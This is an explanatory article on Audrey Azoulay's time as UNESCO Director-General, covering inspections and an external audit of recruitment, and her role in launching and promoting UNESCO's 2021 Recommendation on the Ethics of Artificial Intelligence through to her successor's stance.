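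Transfers at equal grade, which move an employee to another post without competition, rose from 15 in 2017 to 61 in 2022, fell to 25 in 2023 and rose again to 56 in 2024. The inspector took the peaks as a sign of over-reliance on discretionary appointments. Management answered that the rules permit these transfers, that they are the only way to fill a post without advertising it, and that several levels of managers share the authority to approve them. UNESCO also ran three exercises to move staff between duty stations, so part of the rise may be ordinary rotation, and the totals alone don't show how many transfers were unjustified.

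Some member states complained that a few nationalities were over-represented. The number of French employees rose from 357 in October 2017 to 409 in October 2025. This increase of about 15% matched the growth in total staff between 2018 and 2024, so the French share hardly changed. Goitsemang noted that an agency based in Paris naturally hires many French people, particularly for support jobs. In the smaller group of posts subject to geographical targets, French employees rose from 45 to 59 and Chinese employees from 10 to 27, though none of these figures shows why anyone was hired.

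Staff told the inspectors in confidence that they suspected favouritism and political influence in appointments. The review explicitly treats such statements as evidence of perceptions, not as findings of fact. UNESCO's own staff surveys are firmer evidence of low morale. Engagement fell from 70% in 2021 to 50% in 2024, and only 44% of respondents trusted the agency to handle misconduct cases fairly. In the same survey, 29% reported experiencing discrimination, harassment or abuse of authority. These are also self-reports and do not identify who was responsible. Her administration pointed to its action plans on mental health and well-being, but did not give the inspectors the plans it had drawn up in response to the surveys, so the inspectors could not judge whether it had acted on the results.

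### The South African audit

In autumn 2025, at Azoulay's last session as Director-General, the Board requested an audit of recruitment during 2024–2025. Goitsemang called it "necessary and timely" because it could establish whether UNESCO had followed its own rules.

Tsakani Maluleke, the Auditor-General of South Africa, is UNESCO's external auditor for 2024 to 2029, according to SAnews. She submitted a report to the Board in mid-September 2026, apparently in response to its request. The report covers the agency's management in 2024–2025, particularly recruitment, and is critical of both the former leadership and its personnel practices, according to Africa Intelligence's *Auditor general's report criticises former UNESCO leadership and HR practices* (2026).

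The audit is a more serious problem for Azoulay's reputation than the staff surveys because it was done by an independent auditor with a mandate from the member states. However, it covers only the last two of her eight years, and criticism of a leadership's practices is different from a finding that a particular appointment broke the rules.

Its publication set off a diplomatic row between France and the Board's chair, Nasser bin Hamad Al Hinzab of Qatar, according to Africa Intelligence's *Audit of French national Azoulay’s tenure at UNESCO causes unease in Paris* (2026). Qatar's candidate had lost to Azoulay in 2017, but that is not evidence about the chair's motives, let alone about the South African auditor's work. Azoulay does not seem to have replied publicly to the audit either. El-Enany's administration must report to the Board in autumn 2027 on what it has done about the inspector's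 recommendations.

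## How artificial intelligence became one of her priorities

Artificial intelligence became one of Azoulay's public priorities between April and July 2018, about half a year into her first term. Accounts of her first speech to the Executive Board, on 10 April, list Africa, gender equality and education as her top priorities and do not mention AI. On 11 June she opened a seminar on AI that the delegations of Brazil and Turkey had organised at UNESCO's headquarters. She already had a plan for a discussion of AI ethics within the agency, which the electronic musician Jean-Michel Jarre, a UNESCO goodwill ambassador, offered to support, according to the South Asia Foundation's *Mme. France Marquet, SAF Representative to UNESCO, attended Reflection on artificial intelligence* (2018).

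She made a more definite proposal on 28 June, at a peace forum on the South Korean island of Jeju. *Address by Audrey Azoulay, Director-General of UNESCO* (2018) placed AI under the first of three global challenges, ahead of climate change and population growth. She said UNESCO would try to work out an ethical framework for AI, which might later lead to a set of agreed principles.

Three weeks later she met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. According to Business Standard's *Unesco Director General seeks global debate on AI* (2018), she told reporters that AI raised questions about military uses, security and individual freedoms, and that the world needed a conversation about its ethics "which cannot happen without China". She had a practical reason to say so, since the United States was about to leave UNESCO and China would be the only one of the two leading AI countries still a member.

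### Her case for a UNESCO standard

Azoulay made her case most fully in an interview that summer in UNESCO's magazine, The UNESCO Courier (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2018), and in an essay published on 21 December in the United Nations magazine UN Chronicle (United Nations, 2018).

Azoulay argued that AI fell within UNESCO's mandate because it was going to change how pupils learn and how teachers train, and was already in use in the agency's other fields. Heritage specialists reconstructed damaged sites with 3D imaging, as UNESCO planned to do in Mosul, and marine scientists used AI to classify pictures of plankton and count whales and seabirds. Yet no international ethical framework covered all uses of AI. She warned that separate initiatives by companies, governments and researchers would lead to a "pick-and-choose" approach to ethics. UNESCO also had experience writing standards for a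 new science, with declarations on the human genome in 1997, genetic data in 2003 and bioethics in 2005.

UNESCO's mandate gives it a stake in AI, but doesn't explain why an agency for education and culture should write rules for banks, police forces or armies. The eventual standard reflects this limit. It covers ethical issues only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", according to the text in AI4Europe's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

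She was right that a framework was missing, though others were also working on one. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, set up an expert group on AI principles in 2018 and adopted them in May 2019. UNESCO had the advantage of counting nearly every country as a member.

The genetics precedent is good evidence that UNESCO can get governments to agree on a text, but a weaker guide to what happens afterwards. Much genetic research took place in laboratories that already answered to public funders and medical regulators, while Azoulay pointed out that the "giants of the web" were among the main investors in AI.

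### The risks she named

Azoulay told The UNESCO Courier that algorithms trained on ordinary human language had picked up its stereotypes, and she worried about machines that behaved in racist or hostile ways. She also argued that the technological divide would multiply existing social gaps. For example, teaching software that adapts to each pupil was too expensive for most of the world. She expected automation to disrupt the labour market and make jobs less secure.

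Her privacy concerns ranged from personal data to targeted advertising, and she linked AI to censorship and to monopolies over information. She raised accountability mostly through questions, such as who is responsible if an accident occurs and who decides which values a machine acquires in training. In her essay for the United Nations, she also asked whether people remain free when software anticipates and guides their desires.

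She was cautious and rather vague about the autonomy of machines. In the interview she observed that machines were gaining a little more autonomy each day, and asked how far their power to make decisions should go. In December she wrote that the guiding principle of AI is "not to become autonomous or replace human intelligence". This makes more sense as a rule she wanted developers to follow than as a description of the field, since the developers of self-driving cars were plainly seeking autonomy already.

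Neither text discusses at length the possibility that people could lose control of AI. Some contributors to the same issue of the Courier discussed it, mainly to dismiss it. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia wrote that machines pose no existential threat to humanity, and the magazine's glossary described artificial general intelligence as "pure fiction, for now".

The editors of The UNESCO Courier called for regulation more strongly than Azoulay did, describing an international regulatory tool as "indispensable" in their introduction to her interview. She said only that UNESCO should lead a debate that would make it possible, "if Member States so wish", to establish common ethical principles. The editors quoted this sentence at the front of the issue but left out the condition.

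Member States' agreement matters because only governments can adopt a standard. Azoulay kept this condition in the December essay, where she wrote that the debates "could eventually lead, with the agreement of Member States" to a set of principles. She also tied AI to her original priorities, arguing that Africa should help develop the technology as well as benefit from it, and that AI applications should not reproduce society's biases against women.

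### From a proposal to a mandate

The formal work began in August 2018, when COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of scientific knowledge and technology, was asked for a preliminary study on AI. Meanwhile, UNESCO organised public debates, starting with one on AI and Africa in Marrakech that December. The largest was a conference in Paris on 4 March 2019, held with the Japanese government.

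Azoulay was more insistent in Paris than she had been the previous summer. "The time is more than ripe to define the ethical principles" for AI, she said, according to Speech Technology's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence Urge Rights-based Governance*. She argued that data reflect people's choices, which society, and not scientists alone, should discuss before systems built on them come into use. She also accepted that some categories of jobs would disappear, as Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019) recorded.

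By then she could point to COMEST's work. The commission's working group drew on its earlier reports on robots and the internet of things. COMEST's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warns that it does not necessarily represent the views of member states. According to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, the commission noted in the study the same gap as Azoulay, the lack of any global instrument covering all the fields that shape AI.

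In November 2019 the General Conference instructed the Director-General to prepare a standard "in the form of a recommendation" and submit it in 2021, as UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* records. This settled the text's legal status before drafting began. Under UNESCO's constitution, a recommendation needs only a simple majority in the General Conference and is not binding, whereas a convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. Governments must still put a recommendation before their competent authorities within a year and report on what they have done.

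### Drafting and negotiation

In March 2020 UNESCO asked 24 experts to write a draft. The consultations that followed involved experts from 155 countries, UN agencies, universities such as Stanford, and companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to IFACCA (2020), an international federation of arts councils. The public could respond through an online survey. A research centre in Slovenia ran a regional consultation covering 17 countries. In a speech on 29 March 2021, Azoulay thanked the centre and said that the draft was final and that governments would discuss it in the spring (*Video address by Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General of UNESCO*, 2021). The United States was not a member of UNESCO during the negotiation.

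One sentence in the preamble of the experts' draft, UNESCO (2020), noted that dealing with ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation". The adopted version, UNESCO (2021), changed this to "innovation and development". It also mentions fundamental freedoms alongside human rights, and calls for "ethically-conducted" research where the draft had "new and responsible practices". The word "development" may be there because poorer countries have long pressed for it in UN documents, though it could simply refer to developing the technology.

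UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, and Azoulay presented it on 25 November. UNESCO had 193 member states at the time. She later referred to 194 member states, the total after the United States rejoined in 2023.

Under the Recommendation, governments should give people access to their personal data and the ability to erase it, keep ultimate responsibility for AI with humans, and not grant AI systems legal personality. They should also assess AI's environmental effects, including energy use and raw material extraction. The Recommendation also sets out policies for areas such as education, culture, work and health.

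In its announcement, reproduced in India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, UNESCO said the text "explicitly bans" social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. The document has no legal force, so "bans" is too strong. Governments that practise mass surveillance also accepted the clause, which is easier to do when nobody can enforce it.

The Recommendation also provides for two tools. An ethical impact assessment examines how a particular AI system may affect people, society and the environment. The Readiness Assessment Methodology checks whether a country's laws, institutions and technical infrastructure are adequate for governing AI.

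### How much of it was her work

According to the same announcement, Azoulay launched the project in 2018. The announcement comes from the agency she ran, but the dates mostly support the claim. She proposed a framework in June, before COMEST received its request in August, and she kept promoting the idea until governments took it up. A later speaker biography, *Audrey Azoulay*, lists AI and its ethics among her major projects, along with Mosul and education for girls.

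Several of the questions Azoulay asked in 2018 were already in COMEST's report on robotics. The report dates from November 2017, the month she took office, so the commission prepared it under her predecessor. It distinguishes robots whose programmes fully determine their behaviour from "cognitive" robots, which learn and whose decisions people cannot reliably predict. This makes it hard to say who is accountable for what cognitive robots do, and the commission made human responsibility the principle that connects its others, including privacy, safety and justice. According to the summary in The UNESCO Courier, the commission also warned against autonomous weapons.

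Gabriela Ramos, who later ran briefly to succeed Azoulay, joined UNESCO in 2020 as assistant director-general for social and human sciences, the department that handled the drafting. She oversaw much of the consultation and negotiation, but arrived after the member states had given their mandate. Member states made the two decisions that counted legally, in 2019 and 2021.

"Launched" is a fair word for Azoulay's part, although she didn't write the text. UNESCO might well have produced something on AI without her, given COMEST's head start and competition from the OECD. She probably made it happen sooner and got more governments to pay attention.

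### From principles to tools

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after the Recommendation's adoption. The Recommendation defines AI broadly enough to cover chatbots, so UNESCO did not need a new text. In March 2023 researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Azoulay responded by urging governments to implement the Recommendation without delay. That September UNESCO issued guidance on generative AI in education, which suggested a minimum age of 13 for using it in class.

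Azoulay's emphasis had shifted by the time she spoke at UNESCO's third global forum on AI ethics, in Bangkok on 25 June 2025. The Nation's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025) reports that she still warned that AI could widen inequality and still praised its promise, now with examples from rural healthcare and farming. But most of the speech as reported is about implementation. More than 70 countries were using the readiness assessment, including seven of the ten members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. UNESCO had trained over 8,000 judges and other legal professionals. It had also set up a business council that included Microsoft and was about to launch networks for civil society groups and for the authorities that supervise AI.

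The questions about autonomy and who instils values in machines do not appear in that report. The newspaper may have left them out of its summary, and speakers at a forum for policymakers naturally talk about policy. Still, she had moved from trying to persuade governments in 2018 that AI ethics was UNESCO's business to telling them in 2025 how UNESCO could help them.

She also called the Recommendation the only global ethical framework for AI, which by then was true only in a narrow sense. The UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and that September the Council of Europe had opened an AI treaty for signature by European and non-European countries. Unlike the Recommendation, the treaty binds the states that ratify it.

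### The trouble with voluntary rules

Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, an assistant secretary-general in the UN Secretary-General's office, objected to voluntary rules at the Paris conference that Azoulay opened in 2019. He said that states were turning to non-binding agreements as they moved from cooperation to competition. "But we cannot rely on everyone to be good," Speech Technology quoted him as saying. If governments left AI to the market, he expected useful applications, but also less privacy and more inequality.

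UNESCO says it helps governments turn the principles into their own laws and institutions. Besides the readiness assessment, Azoulay pointed in Bangkok to the Recommendation's influence on ASEAN's guidelines and the African Union's AI strategy. UNESCO (2021) also says its recommendations contributed to Chile's national AI policy and to the AI bill the Chilean government introduced.

More than 70 countries, over a third of UNESCO's members, are using the tool to examine their own preparedness, which is impressive given that it is voluntary. But a government can complete the assessment without changing anything, and ASEAN's guidelines are also voluntary. Chile is a better example because it has introduced a bill, which would become binding law if passed.

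A treaty would probably have taken longer than two years to negotiate, and the states most in need of restraint could have declined to ratify it. UNESCO's approach suits a government that wants to regulate AI but lacks the expertise. The readiness assessment can do little about the governments and companies Hochschild was talking about, which would rather not be good.

### El-Enany and the role of "moderator"

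Khaled El-Enany, Azoulay's successor, has kept AI among UNESCO's top priorities. In an AFP interview published on 18 September 2026, he said that AI and the sciences had accounted for most of his speeches, trips and conferences in his first ten months. He argued that UNESCO is uniquely placed to act as a "moderator" in the global debate on AI because it talks to governments, universities and technology companies (Noovo Info, *L'UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l'IA*, 2026).

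His approach to putting the Recommendation into practice is close to hers. He said that UNESCO must not stop at texts and that it was working with more than 80 governments to prepare them for AI. This may not be an increase on Azoulay's 70, since she was counting users of one tool. He shares her concern about inequality, remarking that every country wants AI but not all take part in making it.

He warned more strongly than her 2018 texts about the danger of the technology itself. After months of incidents and warnings from researchers and company leaders, he said AI risked getting "out of control" if nobody intervened. He was speaking a week before Pope Leo XIV, whom he called an "indispensable partner", was due to discuss AI at UNESCO. To act as a moderator, UNESCO also needs the main participants to take part, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is due to leave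 the organization again at the end of the year.
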